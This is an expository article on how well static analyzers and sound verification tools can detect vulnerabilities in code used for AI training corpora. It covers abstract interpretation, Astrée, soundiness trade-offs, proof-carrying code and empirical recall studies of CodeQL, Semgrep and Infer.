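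### Why the theorems give no miss rate

The halting problem is undecidable in all these languages, but the smallest achievable share of errors approaches zero in some and not in others. Undecidability alone therefore does not determine that share, which depends on how programs are encoded and how often each kind occurs.

The share of errors also includes false alarms, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerable programs are missed. Because density is a limit, it places no restriction on programs below any particular size, and a lookup table could supply every answer for those.

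The results are also about halting rather than out-of-bounds writes. The `serve` function turns a hard halting question into a hard question about out-of-bounds writes, but programs of that form are a small fraction of all programs, so the percentages would not carry over even if they were known.

The same scanner can have different recall depending on how programmers write their code. Suppose it catches every SQL injection written in a single file and none that is split across two. If 900 of the 1,000 injections in a corpus are in single files, its recall is 90%. If only 100 were, its recall would be 10%, though Rice's theorem applies equally in both cases.

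### Random programs and public repositories

Code on GitHub is in some ways easier to analyze than a random sample of all possible programs, because programmers have to convince themselves that their code works, and colleagues have to be able to read and change it. Programmers usually write loops that go through a list, and rarely write loops whose ending depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

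Some evidence comes from *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026), which tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a contest for verification tools. The models had to judge whether each program stops on every possible input. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) had an F1 score of 0.98 on programs that stop and 0.97 on programs that can run forever. F1 combines recall with the share of verdicts that are right, and its maximum is 1. However, every program in the contest has a known answer, so the set excludes any program that nobody could settle.

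In other ways, real code is harder to analyze than random code. Most of Hamkins and Miasnikov's machines are easy to judge because they crash within a few steps. A web server is meant to run for months and handle any input that strangers send it, and it relies on libraries and services whose code may not be in the repository. Programmers also tend to fix the flaws they notice, so the ones left in published code may be harder to find than the average flaw.

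Sultan and colleagues found that the models' scores fell as programs got longer, and that GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads. GPT-5 gave a proof that a checking tool accepted in only 41% of the cases where it correctly judged that a program could run forever. The contest's tools mostly target small, self-contained programs, so even these results come from code simpler than a typical repository.

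## Can a scanner be built that misses nothing?

Engineers have built scanners that miss nothing, but only for a fixed list of flaws. This doesn't contradict the halting proof, because a scanner can avoid misses by accepting false alarms. The main technique is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The best-known tool based on it, the Astrée analyzer, has proved that an Airbus's flight control software contains no run-time errors. The technique is much less suited to code in a training corpus.

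### How abstract interpretation covers every run

This C code fills a ten-slot table with zeros:

```c
int table[10];
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    table[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

A concrete state is the exact value of every variable at one moment. This program has few concrete states, but a program that reads input can have too many to list. Abstract interpretation therefore replaces sets of states with simpler descriptions, and the descriptions a tool can use make up its abstract domain. In the interval domain, the tool records only the lowest and highest values each variable might have. If a variable can be 2, 4 or 6, its interval is [2, 6], which also includes 3 and 5. The interval is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every value that occurs and may include some that never do.

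The tool then runs the program on intervals instead of numbers:

1. When the program first reaches the top of the loop, `i` is in [0, 0].
2. One round adds 1, which gives [1, 1]. The tool merges this with the starting interval, so `i` is now in [0, 1] at the top of the loop.
3. The next round gives [0, 2], the one after that [0, 3], and so on.
4. At [0, 10], the test `i < 10` lets only [0, 9] into the loop. Adding 1 gives [1, 10], and merging that with [0, 0] gives [0, 10] again. More rounds would change nothing, so the tool has reached a fixpoint.

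The fixpoint covers every run, however long, because the starting value is in the interval and any iteration that begins with a value in the interval ends with a value in it. Inside the loop `i` is always in [0, 9], so every write stays within the table.

Some loops run a billion times, or until they reach a limit that the user supplies, and the tool can't follow them round by round. It uses widening instead. When the upper bound rises from 0 to 1, the tool treats the bound as unlimited and extends the interval to [0, ∞]. It then checks this interval by analyzing one more round. The loop test cuts the interval to [0, 9], and the round gives [0, 10] after merging. That lies inside [0, ∞], so [0, ∞] covers every run. A further pass, called narrowing, tightens the interval to [0, 10]. In other programs, widening overshoots in ways that narrowing can't correct, and the tool raises a false alarm.

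### A false alarm and a miss

Suppose that `x` is either -1 or 1, and a program computes 100 / |x|. The answer is always 100. The smallest interval that contains both values is [-1, 1], which also contains 0. To compute |x|, the program keeps `x` if it is at least 0, which gives [0, 1], and otherwise flips its sign, which gives [1, 1]. Merging the two results gives [0, 1], which still contains 0, so the tool can't rule out a division by zero and flags safe code.

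In *Program analysis*, Bruni and Gori (2024) give a similar example in which `x` can be any odd number. The absolute value of an odd number is at least 1, but an interval analysis gives a lower bound of 0.

A more detailed domain would remove this alarm. A tool that analyzes x = -1 and x = 1 separately finds that |x| is 1 in both cases. But the extra detail takes more time and memory, and some other safe program will still trigger a false alarm.

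A tool that follows each loop for only a few rounds makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the table code had `i <= 10` instead of `i < 10`. The eleventh round would write to `table[10]`, one slot past the end. A tool that stops after five rounds checks only the values 0 to 4 for `i` and reports nothing. The interval analysis finds that `i` can be anywhere in [0, 10] inside the loop, and flags the write. According to Cousot's *Verification by Abstract Interpretation, Soundness and Abstract Induction*, cutting a computation short can only prove that there are bugs near the start of a run.

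### What Astrée proves, and about which programs

Astrée looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, out-of-bounds array indexes and arithmetic overflow. Its developers at the École normale supérieure in Paris designed it for software that controls machines by repeatedly reading sensors and setting outputs. Cousot's *The Verification Grand Challenge and Abstract Interpretation* says that Astrée accepted only programs that had no recursion, never requested extra memory while running, and had no expressions with side effects. Astrée has since dropped the restriction on memory.

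In November 2003, the static analyzer Astrée automatically proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz PC.

A proof like this requires zero alarms, because each unexplained alarm could be a real error. Even a low rate of false alarms produces too many in a large program. Cousot calculates that one false alarm per 100 operations would give 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

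Astrée reaches zero false alarms through specialization. Control software is full of digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, and simple intervals don't bound their outputs well. Astrée recognizes these filters and bounds their values with ellipsoids. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) describes two stages of tuning. The developers first refine the analyzer for a family of programs, and the user then adjusts its parameters for one program. Airbus engineers had to do the second stage themselves. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas) reports that the tool at first produced a small number of false alarms, which the engineers then had to reduce to zero.

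This precision does not carry over to other software. Cousot says that users who have seen these results want equally good ones on any C program, and that this is "obviously" impossible. Even within aviation, some software is asynchronous, meaning that the timing of separate tasks can vary. *INS*, a project page from the French research agency ANR, describes such software as "much harder", and Astrée's developers started a separate prototype for it.

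### What a guarantee covers

Astrée's guarantee covers run-time errors and any extra conditions the user writes into the program. A missing permission check is not a run-time error, so a program can pass with no alarms and still let a stranger read private files.

The guarantee also stops at the first error. After an out-of-bounds write, a C program may do anything, even overwrite its own instructions, so Astrée describes each run only up to that point. If an engineer dismisses a real alarm as false, the guarantee doesn't cover what the program does after that error. A filter based on such a tool should therefore keep only programs with no alarms.

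Users may also have to describe the environment, such as the range of a sensor's readings or the longest time the program will run. If a sensor sends a value outside that range, the proof no longer applies.

The analysis must also match the way the machine computes. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, compute the factorial of 30 with the same function written in OCaml and Haskell. Haskell returns the correct 33-digit number. OCaml returns 458793068007522304, because its ordinary integers have a fixed size and the result doesn't fit. A proof that treats integers as unlimited would hold for the Haskell program but not the OCaml one. Compilers can introduce errors too, so Xavier Leroy's C compiler, CompCert, comes with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly.

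Finally, the analyzer itself may have bugs. Cousot divides an analyzer's work into three phases: finding a description of the program's states, checking that every program step preserves the description, and checking that the description rules out errors. Only the two checks have to be correct. In the table example, it doesn't matter whether the tool found [0, 10] by counting, widening or guessing, as long as it correctly checks that the interval holds at the start and after each round.

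### Should practical scanners aim for soundness?

Most practical scanners are unsound by choice. In 2015 ten researchers, one of them the Møller of the *Static Program Analysis* textbook, defended this practice in a manifesto. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, said they did not know of a single realistic whole-program tool that doesn't deliberately ignore some possible behaviour. They call a tool "soundy" if it covers most of a language soundly and skips a few features that experts know to be difficult. These are their examples:

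| Language | Features that tools often skip | What the analysis then misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C and C++ | Jumps from one function into another (`setjmp`/`longjmp`), arithmetic on pointers, pointers made from other values | Changes to any part of the program's memory |
| Java and C# | Reflection, which chooses code at run time | Possibly much of the program |
| Java | Calls to code in other languages (JNI) | Side effects of that code |
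| JavaScript | `eval`, which runs text as code, and code loaded while the program runs | Whole stretches of execution |
| JavaScript | Data passed through the web page | The path that the data takes |

As with reflection, a tool could stay sound by assuming that `eval` might do anything, but it would then flag nearly everything after the call. It would also run more slowly, because it would have to track huge sets of possibilities. A typical tool instead treats `eval` as doing nothing unless it can determine exactly which text the call will run.

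The skipped features include `eval`, which Livshits and colleagues say very few large JavaScript programs avoid altogether. When they asked experts for a reliable survey of how often C programs use dangerous features, nobody could name one. They object that papers bury these omissions or call the tools sound, and they want researchers to state what a tool skips and measure how much that matters.

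Astrée reached its results on a restricted form of C, so it is not quite a counterexample. Smaragdakis, who also co-wrote the manifesto, says more generally in a set of slides that published soundness proofs apply to a limited language, not the full one that programmers use.

Cousot is much more critical of unsound tools. He says they are far easier to build and they sell well, but they do not succeed with subtle errors or with high-quality software such as that used in aerospace.

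Both sides accept that soundness involves trade-offs. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues describe a trade-off among the bugs a tool misses, the computing time it needs and the time people spend on its output. They predict that unsound tools will come first in almost every field, and that sound ones will follow where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. They include security-critical software among these fields, whereas the manifesto lists security analysis among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness.

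The case for soundness is stronger when attackers are looking for flaws. Finney, writing for the CHERI Alliance, an industry group that promotes memory protection in hardware, points out that developers must fix every serious vulnerability while an attacker needs only one. A scanner that catches 95% of flaws but ignores everything that passes through `eval` may be good enough for a team that wants fewer crashes. But an attacker who knows about the gap can concentrate on the code that uses `eval`, where the 95% catch rate offers little protection.

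This argument is weaker for a training corpus. Most people who publish code on GitHub aren't trying to get flaws past a filter, so the average share of flaws that a scanner catches is a reasonable guide to what remains, though a poor one to examples that an attacker has planted. If most of the surviving flaws involve features that scanners skip, a model could learn to write flaws that its users' scanners also miss.

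### Can a developer tell which programs will cause false alarms?

A developer who plans to use a sound filter would like to know in advance how much safe code it will delete. Carpenter and Giacobazzi proved that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that a given domain handles without losing precision. They also proved a more encouraging result about these programs, but it is easy to misread.

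A program that returns 100 if its input is 7 and otherwise runs forever will never return anything if its input is always 0 or 10. The interval domain replaces those two inputs with [0, 10], which includes 7, so the analysis predicts that the program might return 100. The domain loses precision here because expanding the inputs to [0, 10] changes the description of the outputs.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi show how to transform any program into one that the domain handles precisely. The new program works as follows:

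1. If the input is outside the description of the expected inputs, it does whatever the original did.
2. If the input is inside the description, it computes the original's output but holds it back.
3. It runs the original on more and more of the expected inputs and updates the description of their outputs.
4. It releases the output once the description includes it. If that never happens, it runs forever.

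In the example, the new program runs forever on every input, including the expected inputs 0 and 10, so it never returns 100. The interval domain describes it perfectly. The transformation doesn't change the results for programs the domain already handled precisely.

An algorithm can produce a list of programs by applying the transformation to every program. The domain handles every program on the list precisely, and for any other program it handles precisely, the list has at least one that computes the same function. The list is therefore a "covering" of the precise programs. There is also a decidable covering, meaning an algorithm can tell whether any given program belongs to it.

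A decidable covering can leave out many programs that the domain handles precisely, as long as it has a substitute for each. So if a function from GitHub isn't in the covering, a developer still can't tell whether the domain would handle it precisely. Transforming the function and checking whether its behaviour changes doesn't help either, because no algorithm can decide that for every program.

A program that can be analyzed precisely isn't necessarily safe, since a domain can describe a vulnerable program perfectly. The theorem is also about the best possible analysis of a whole program in one step. A real tool analyzes one statement at a time, so it can lose precision even on programs in the covering, and its results depend on how the programmer wrote the code.

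Carpenter and Giacobazzi suggest that their transformation could lead to methods for repairing code that analyzers handle badly. In its current form, it would be poorly suited to cleaning a corpus, because it removes false alarms by making some programs hang. A developer has to run a sound filter to find out how much code it would keep.

### Filters that keep only proved code

The filters described so far delete what a scanner flags and keep the rest. A stricter filter would keep only code that a sound scanner has proved safe. If the scanner's assumptions hold, no vulnerabilities of the kinds it covers would remain.

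In the earlier corpus of 1,000 functions, 50 were vulnerable, and the ordinary scanner kept 961 functions, 30 of them vulnerable. If a sound scanner covers all the flaws in question and can prove 40% of the 950 safe functions safe, the strict filter keeps 380 functions, none of them vulnerable, and deletes 570 safe ones. The 40% is illustrative. For real code, the share depends on the language, the tool and how much of each program is present.

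Parolini's *Sound Abstract Nonexploitability Analysis* covers 77 ordinary C programs from GNU Coreutils, a package of basic command-line tools. The longest has 4,188 lines. A sound analysis raised 4,715 alarms about possible run-time errors, or about 61 per program. If the alarms were spread at all evenly, a filter that required zero alarms would delete almost the whole package, although people have used and tested these tools for decades.

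Parolini then asked which of the errors an attacker could trigger, and proved that an attacker could not trigger 3,498 of them, or 74%. This is a better question for a security filter, because a bug that no attacker can trigger isn't a vulnerability. But 1,217 alarms remain, about 16 per program.

Loose functions are harder still. If a function writes to `table[index]` and relies on missing callers to check the index, a sound scanner must allow for any index and flag the write. A function that calls a missing library has the same problem, because the library might do anything. Even when the libraries are available, somebody has to describe what they do. Researchers at an October 2025 seminar on sound analysis listed the modelling of large libraries as an open problem, according to *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, 2025). They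 also said that just defining precisely what programs in a real language do takes a great deal of work. A strict filter would have to delete everything in any language that has no sound scanner, and a corpus such as The Stack v3 contains hundreds of languages.

Sound analysis can also cover flaws other than memory errors. Ferrara and colleagues note that web security has revived interest in it, for example to prove that a program has no SQL injection. Such a tool would reject `find_user`, which joins a name of unknown origin into a query, and could accept the version with a placeholder. Here the strict filter does what a developer would want, even without access to the code that calls the function.

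Code that uses reflection, complicated pointers or many libraries would be deleted more often than short functions that do arithmetic on local variables, because it is harder to prove safe. A model trained on what remains would have few examples of such code to learn from, and might write it badly when a user asks for it.

### Memory-safe languages

A filter could avoid much of this problem by selecting code in memory-safe languages. In C, nothing stops a program from writing to `table[5000]` when the table has ten slots. In Java or Python, the running program checks each index and raises an error if it is out of range. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can't use the bad index to overwrite other data. The language guarantees this for every ordinary program, so the filter only has to check each file's language.

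Languages can also rule out errors before a program runs. Xie and colleagues call type systems the classic case of an analysis where soundness is very desirable. The designers of C and C++ deliberately chose unsound type systems for convenience and speed. Java, the first widely used language with a type system intended to be sound, appeared only in the mid-1990s. Rust, a newer language, checks most uses of pointers at compile time, which provides memory safety with little loss of speed.

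These guarantees have gaps, but the gaps are usually visible. Java programs can call C code, and Rust programmers can switch off some checks in blocks marked `unsafe`. A filter can look for files that contain either and delete them or analyze them separately.

Memory safety does not prevent most other vulnerabilities. The `find_user` function, for example, is written in Python and is still open to SQL injection. Dropping C and C++ from the corpus would also leave a model with little ability to work on operating systems, device software and the many existing programs in those languages. Hardware protection of the kind Finney describes attaches bounds and permissions to each pointer, and it can stop an out-of-bounds write while a C program runs. But the faulty source code would still be in the corpus, where a model could learn from it.

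### Code that comes with a proof

Another way to keep more safe code is to ask for a proof with it. In proof-carrying code, the producer supplies a program with a proof that it has some property, and the recipient verifies the proof with a simple checker. The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer, because the checker rejects a faulty proof.

For the table example, the proof could be the single statement that `i` is between 0 and 10 at the top of the loop. The checker confirms that this is true at the start, that one round of the loop keeps it true, and that it makes every write safe. It needs no widening or search, which is the practical difference between verification and analysis. Xie and colleagues say that a little added information can turn an undecidable problem into one that a tool solves in linear time (proportional to the length of the program).

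Almost no code on GitHub comes with such proofs, and they used to take a lot of work to write. In *Is Static Analysis Successful?*, Cousot (2020) described theorem provers as slow and usable only by specialists, with proofs that have to change whenever the program does. CompCert, a compiler that has been proved correct, let Airbus cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%, according to Bernardi and colleagues. But widely used compilers such as GCC and LLVM are 10 to 50 times larger, and Cousot considered proofs on that scale beyond human effort.

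Language models change this because they can write proofs, and a checker can test each one. A developer could have a model try to prove the safety of every function that a sound scanner fails to clear, and keep only the functions whose proofs pass. The checker would reject wrong proofs, so they would waste computing time but not let a vulnerable function through. A safe function would be discarded if every attempt to prove it safe failed.

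In Sultan and colleagues' tests, when GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, it could prove this less than half the time. That result bears on the question only indirectly, because those proofs show that a program has a certain behaviour, whereas a filter needs proofs that a behaviour is impossible. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

Tools for exchanging proofs are also developing. Ferrara and colleagues describe a standard format, now in a second version released in 2024, in which verification tools record statements like the one about `i` so that other tools can check them. One group at the 2025 seminar listed the certification of programs "for sound AI use" as an open problem and called for certificates that can be checked with less work than a full analysis takes.

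A checker confirms only the statement it is given. If a model writes both the proof and the statement, the statement may be true but useless, such as "this function returns or it does not". The developer therefore has to set the statement in advance. This is easy for memory errors, because "no write falls outside its array" applies to every program. For a permission check, someone must first specify who may do what, and a file copied from GitHub rarely includes that information.

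## How many known vulnerabilities do widely used scanners miss?

Widely used scanners usually miss more than half of the known vulnerabilities in real C, C++ and Java code. In published tests, a single scanner missed between about half and more than 90% of them, depending on the tool and on what the researchers counted as a detection. Scanners also flag a lot of safe code, so high recall can mean that a tool flags almost everything.

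### Vulnerable code and its repaired version

Tang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Their 20,000 cases come from 1,116 C and C++ projects, with 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 repaired cases for each year from 2016 to 2025. A vulnerable case is normally a project just before a security fix, and a repaired case is one just after. The researchers ran three releases of CodeQL, three releases of Infer (Meta's scanner) and one version of Semgrep with 170 rules. They counted a case as flagged if a scanner raised any qualifying alert in the changed files.

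| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.50 |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.50 |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.50 |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.50 |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.53 |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.50 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.50 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a scanner's alert counts separate vulnerable cases from repaired ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable case has more alerts than a randomly chosen repaired case, with a tie counting as half. A scanner that always gave the vulnerable case more alerts would score 1, and one that placed its alerts at random would score 0.5.

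A low AUROC is partly due to missing alerts, because a vulnerable case and a repaired case tie when neither is flagged. A scanner that flagged 10% of the vulnerable cases and none of the repaired ones would be quite useful, but it would score only 0.55. The first two columns are therefore better evidence. In six of the seven rows, the scanner flagged repaired code about as often as vulnerable code, so an alert barely helps distinguish them. The exception is Infer's 2024 release, which flagged vulnerable cases twice as often as repaired ones but still missed 90% of the vulnerable cases.

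Semgrep has the highest recall mostly because of one rule, which matches every call to `memset`, a C function that fills a block of memory with a single value. That rule produced 63% of the alerts that counted, and it flagged 3,837 vulnerable cases and 3,932 repaired ones. CodeQL's recall nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026 for a similar reason. The newer release flagged 1,356 more vulnerable cases than the older one, but also 1,376 more repaired ones.

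Tang and colleagues also read the alerts in projects where a scanner's score fell most sharply between two years. Only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts were on a line that the repair changed. Semgrep flagged nine of the cases they read, but none of its alerts identified the flaw the repair fixed. These were extreme cases, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the set. A correct alert can also be on a line that the repair does not change.

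Two of the cases show that an alert can count as a detection without identifying the vulnerability. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, CodeQL's 2024 release warned of a possible overflow on one line. The fix made the program reject an empty header and left that line unchanged, so CodeQL gave the same warning before and after the repair. In libxml2, a library that reads XML files, a programmer had named a variable `delete`. Semgrep parsed it as the C++ command that frees memory and reported eight uses of freed memory, and the case counted as a true positive.

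This test is harder on scanners than ordinary use. The vulnerable and repaired versions of a file may differ by only a few lines, so an alert about anything else in the file appears for both. Scanners might be much better at telling either version from a file that does nothing risky, so the false-positive rates in the table don't apply to safe code in general.

The scoring also has a flaw that may make the scanners look closer to chance than they are. Tang and colleagues sometimes scored a vulnerable case on the files changed by the project's previous edit instead of the files that contained the vulnerability. This happened in 11 of the 20 pairs they examined for Semgrep. In one pair, the music program MilkyTracker destroys an object and then uses it four lines later, but the scored files did not include that code. They did not measure how often this happens across all 20,000 cases.

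### What counts as finding a vulnerability

In an earlier study, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) ran six scanners on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities, each linked to particular functions. Five scanners were free, and the sixth, an unnamed commercial product, found the most vulnerabilities. The table shows the share that the commercial scanner missed under four definitions of a catch, and the share that the best combination of tools missed.

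| What counts as a catch | Best single tool missed | Best combination missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any alert in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| An alert of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| Any alert in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| An alert of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The range of 47% to 80% describes only the best tool, and the other five missed more. Later papers often quote the range as if it covered all six.

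The best combinations each used five tools and flagged 15 percentage points more of the code than the commercial scanner alone, or about 8,300 more of the programs' 55,203 functions. Under the loosest definition, they found 34 more vulnerabilities, about one for every 240 extra functions flagged. Only 223 functions in the whole set contained any of the 192 vulnerabilities. A developer who had to read all these alerts would probably give up, but a filter only has to delete the flagged functions.

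More elaborate analysis did not always help. Flawfinder, a pattern-based scanner that looks for calls to risky C functions, found about as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL under the first two definitions and flagged fewer functions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CodeQL because Lipp and colleagues counted all 59 vulnerabilities in one group of programs, Binutils, as misses after CodeQL had produced no results for it in more than two weeks. The scanner versions are also old, mostly from 2020, with Infer from 2018.

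Even an alert of the right class in the right function may refer to something other than the known bug. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, checked how often this happens using 112 known bugs from Magma, a collection of old bugs put back into newer versions of seven programs. Magma also supplied 111 of the 192 vulnerabilities in the 2022 test. Hassler and colleagues ran five scanners and 13 fuzzers on the programs, giving the fuzzers ten runs of 48 hours each.

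They first matched alerts to bugs automatically, by function and type of weakness. CodeQL found 31 of the 112 bugs and the best fuzzer found 37. Scanners and fuzzers found largely different bugs. Only scanners found 30, only fuzzers found 33, both found 10, and neither found the other 39.

Two researchers then read all 424 scanner alerts in the functions where Magma's makers had inserted bugs. They judged that only 35 described the bug well enough for a code reviewer to identify it. By this standard, the five scanners together found 12 of the 112 bugs. CodeQL found 8, so its recall fell from 28% with automatic matching to 7%. The 2022 figures probably include many accidental matches too, because Lipp and colleagues also matched alerts automatically.

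Someone who wants to fix a bug needs an alert that explains it, so 7% is the fair figure for CodeQL in that case. A filter deletes a function whatever the alert is about, so the relevant definition for filtering is the loosest one, which counts any alert on the function. The five scanners produced about 44,000 alerts on the Magma programs, but Hassler and colleagues report that most of the functions with a bug received none.

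### CodeQL on 130 Java vulnerabilities

Java is memory-safe, so its typical vulnerabilities are different, but scanners miss most of these too. In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested CodeQL's standard security queries, which are its rules, on 130 CVEs in Java projects. They counted a CVE as caught only if CodeQL reported a data path through code that the fix changed. The queries caught 20.0%, even though Wang and colleagues had chosen CVEs in categories the queries cover. Tang and colleagues cite a separate study in which seven Java scanners together missed 70.9% of real vulnerabilities.

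Wang and colleagues then had a language model write a new query for each CVE. The model could read the vulnerability's description and the code that fixed it, and could revise the query up to ten times after seeing how it performed. With these queries, the same CodeQL engine caught 80.0% of the 130 vulnerabilities.

One of the CVEs is in a program that stores files for other software. The program passes XML from web requests to the Java class `XmlMapper` without switching off a feature that lets the XML refer to outside resources. An attacker can use this to read private data. To catch the vulnerability, a query has to specify that this class reads XML and that one particular setting makes it safe. CodeQL can then follow the data.

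The 80.0% shows that CodeQL's engine could represent most of these flaws and that the limitation was in the standard queries. It does not estimate how many unknown vulnerabilities CodeQL could find, because the model was given each answer before it wrote the query. The new queries can occasionally also find other flaws. Wang and colleagues ran one on other projects and reported two previously unknown bugs.

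### Why synthetic tests show recall above 90%

Tests on artificial code give much better results. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java web programs. Its makers put a vulnerability into 1,415 of them and made the other 1,325 safe.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
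| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% | 28.8 |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% | 1.0 |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% | 15.6 |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

SonarQube had high recall because it flagged almost every program, vulnerable or safe. Joern flagged almost none, partly because it comes with very few rules for Java. SonarQube's recall was almost twelve times Joern's, but the two tools were about equally bad at telling vulnerable programs from safe ones.

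Many of the safe programs are designed to look dangerous. One puts a fixed word into a lookup table under one key and text from a web request under another. It then retrieves the fixed word and uses it in a system command. No attacker can influence the command, but CodeQL and Semgrep both flag it. They don't track which value is under which key, so they treat anything from the table as untrusted.

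CodeQL and Semgrep still separate vulnerable programs from safe ones better here than in the test by Tang and colleagues, where both showed almost no ability to do so. The programs here are short and complete, so a scanner doesn't have to reconstruct a large project or trace data through dozens of files. They also cover only 11 familiar types of weakness, such as SQL injection and weak encryption, for which scanners usually have rules.

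Artificial C code has the same problem. Lipp and colleagues point out that the makers of such tests usually plant a bug by changing a single instruction, which makes it fairly easy to spot. They cite a test in which Infer found an average of 79% of the planted bugs across four types of weakness. On their own set of real programs, Infer was among the three scanners that found the fewest vulnerabilities. A developer who chose a filter for its score on an artificial test could therefore greatly overestimate how many vulnerabilities it would find in real code.

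### AI-written samples checked by hand

Scanners do somewhat better on short pieces of AI-written code than on large C projects, but they still make many mistakes. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) used 1,080 Python samples by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with ten samples for each of 108 programming tasks. Each task invites one type of weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for that weakness, and a second independently checked one sample per task.

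The reviewers manually judged 61% of the samples secure. CodeQL flagged nothing in 80% of all samples, and Semgrep flagged nothing in 60%. Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers' only because its errors nearly cancelled out. Its recall was 54%, and 52% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable, so it missed about 190 vulnerable samples and flagged about 210 safe ones. CodeQL's recall was 34%, and 67% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable.

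Firouzi and Ghafari report that CodeQL's verdict matched the reviewers' on 61% of the samples and Semgrep's on 65%. Their other results imply somewhat different figures, about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep. Either way, each scanner was wrong on roughly a third of the samples or more.

Both scanners did better than chance. By the same figures, CodeQL flagged about 11% of the samples the reviewers called secure and Semgrep about 32%, in each case more than 20 points below the scanner's recall. However, the reviewers checked each sample only for the weakness that its task invited. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be correct, because the sample may have a different flaw.

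In one sample that neither scanner flagged, the code is supposed to send visitors only to pages on one permitted site. It compares the address with a pattern but never checks which site the address leads to, so an attacker can write an address that fits the pattern and leads somewhere else. A scanner that only checks whether the programmer validated the address would miss this flaw.

These results also matter for research on AI-written code. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers on secure code generation. Most used scanners to grade the code, and several did not check the grades by hand. In such a study, fewer alerts could mean that a model writes safer code or that it writes flaws the scanner misses.

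### Why scanners miss vulnerabilities

Scanners sometimes miss a flaw because they have no rule for it. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which this was a main reason for missed bugs, often bugs specific to one kind of program. The results for CodeQL on Java fit this explanation, because new queries raised recall from 20% to 80% without any change to the engine. Lipp and colleagues found a similar pattern in C, where the scanners they tested had the least support for two classes of weakness, faulty control flow and failure to sanitize input. When an alert counted only if it was of the right class, all six tools together found 2 of the 19 vulnerabilities in those classes.

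In other cases a scanner has a rule that seems relevant but doesn't describe the flaw. Nagios, a program that monitors computer networks, once crashed when it received a request with no space, such as `#help`, because it passed a null pointer, which points to nothing, to a function that tried to use it. CodeQL has a query for null pointers, but it isn't in the standard set. Tang and colleagues ran that query on the faulty functions in a small test program, and it flagged none of them. CodeQL treats pointers as valid by default, and in this test it did not track the null value from the calling code into the function.

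Some flaws depend on a relation between several values. Varnish, a program that speeds up websites, had a vulnerability in how it tracked its position in a block of incoming data. The fix advances that position by the exact length of each line ending. None of the Semgrep rules that Tang and colleagues inspected expresses that relation, since most look for calls to particular functions.

Scanners can miss vulnerabilities that their rules cover because they never analyze the code. One fix in libxml2 added a call to `memset`, which Semgrep's broadest rule should always flag, but Semgrep found syntax errors throughout the file and reported nothing. Infer has to monitor a project's compilation, and in more than 5,000 cases its 2021 release captured no source files on the first attempt. Those cases were still recorded as successful runs. CodeQL's 2024 release could analyze projects without a full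 build, but it had to find a compiler and didn't check for GCC, one of the most common.

Finally, some vulnerabilities are errors of logic or authorization. BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, accepted connections from devices that the user had never paired with the computer. The fix added a missing check, but nothing in the code had indicated that the check was necessary. The two CodeQL authentication queries that Tang and colleagues examined look instead for untrusted data that reaches a sensitive operation. In MuJS, a JavaScript interpreter, the programmer had called one legitimate function where another was needed. A scanner would need the rules of JavaScript to recognize the mistake.

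None of these studies measured how often each cause occurs in a random sample of misses. The closest evidence is a breakdown of 14 vulnerable cases that Semgrep missed, taken from the extreme cases that Tang and colleagues selected. In five, the scored files did not include the repaired code. In seven, Semgrep had the right files but reported that it could not fully parse them or that a rule had timed out. Only the other two tested the rules without any of these problems.

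### Which misses have to do with undecidability?

Most of these causes are unrelated to undecidability. Somebody can add a missing rule, and a parsing failure is an engineering problem. Both would cause misses even if every question about programs were decidable. When a scanner overlooks a missing authorization check, it usually lacks the information needed to detect it.

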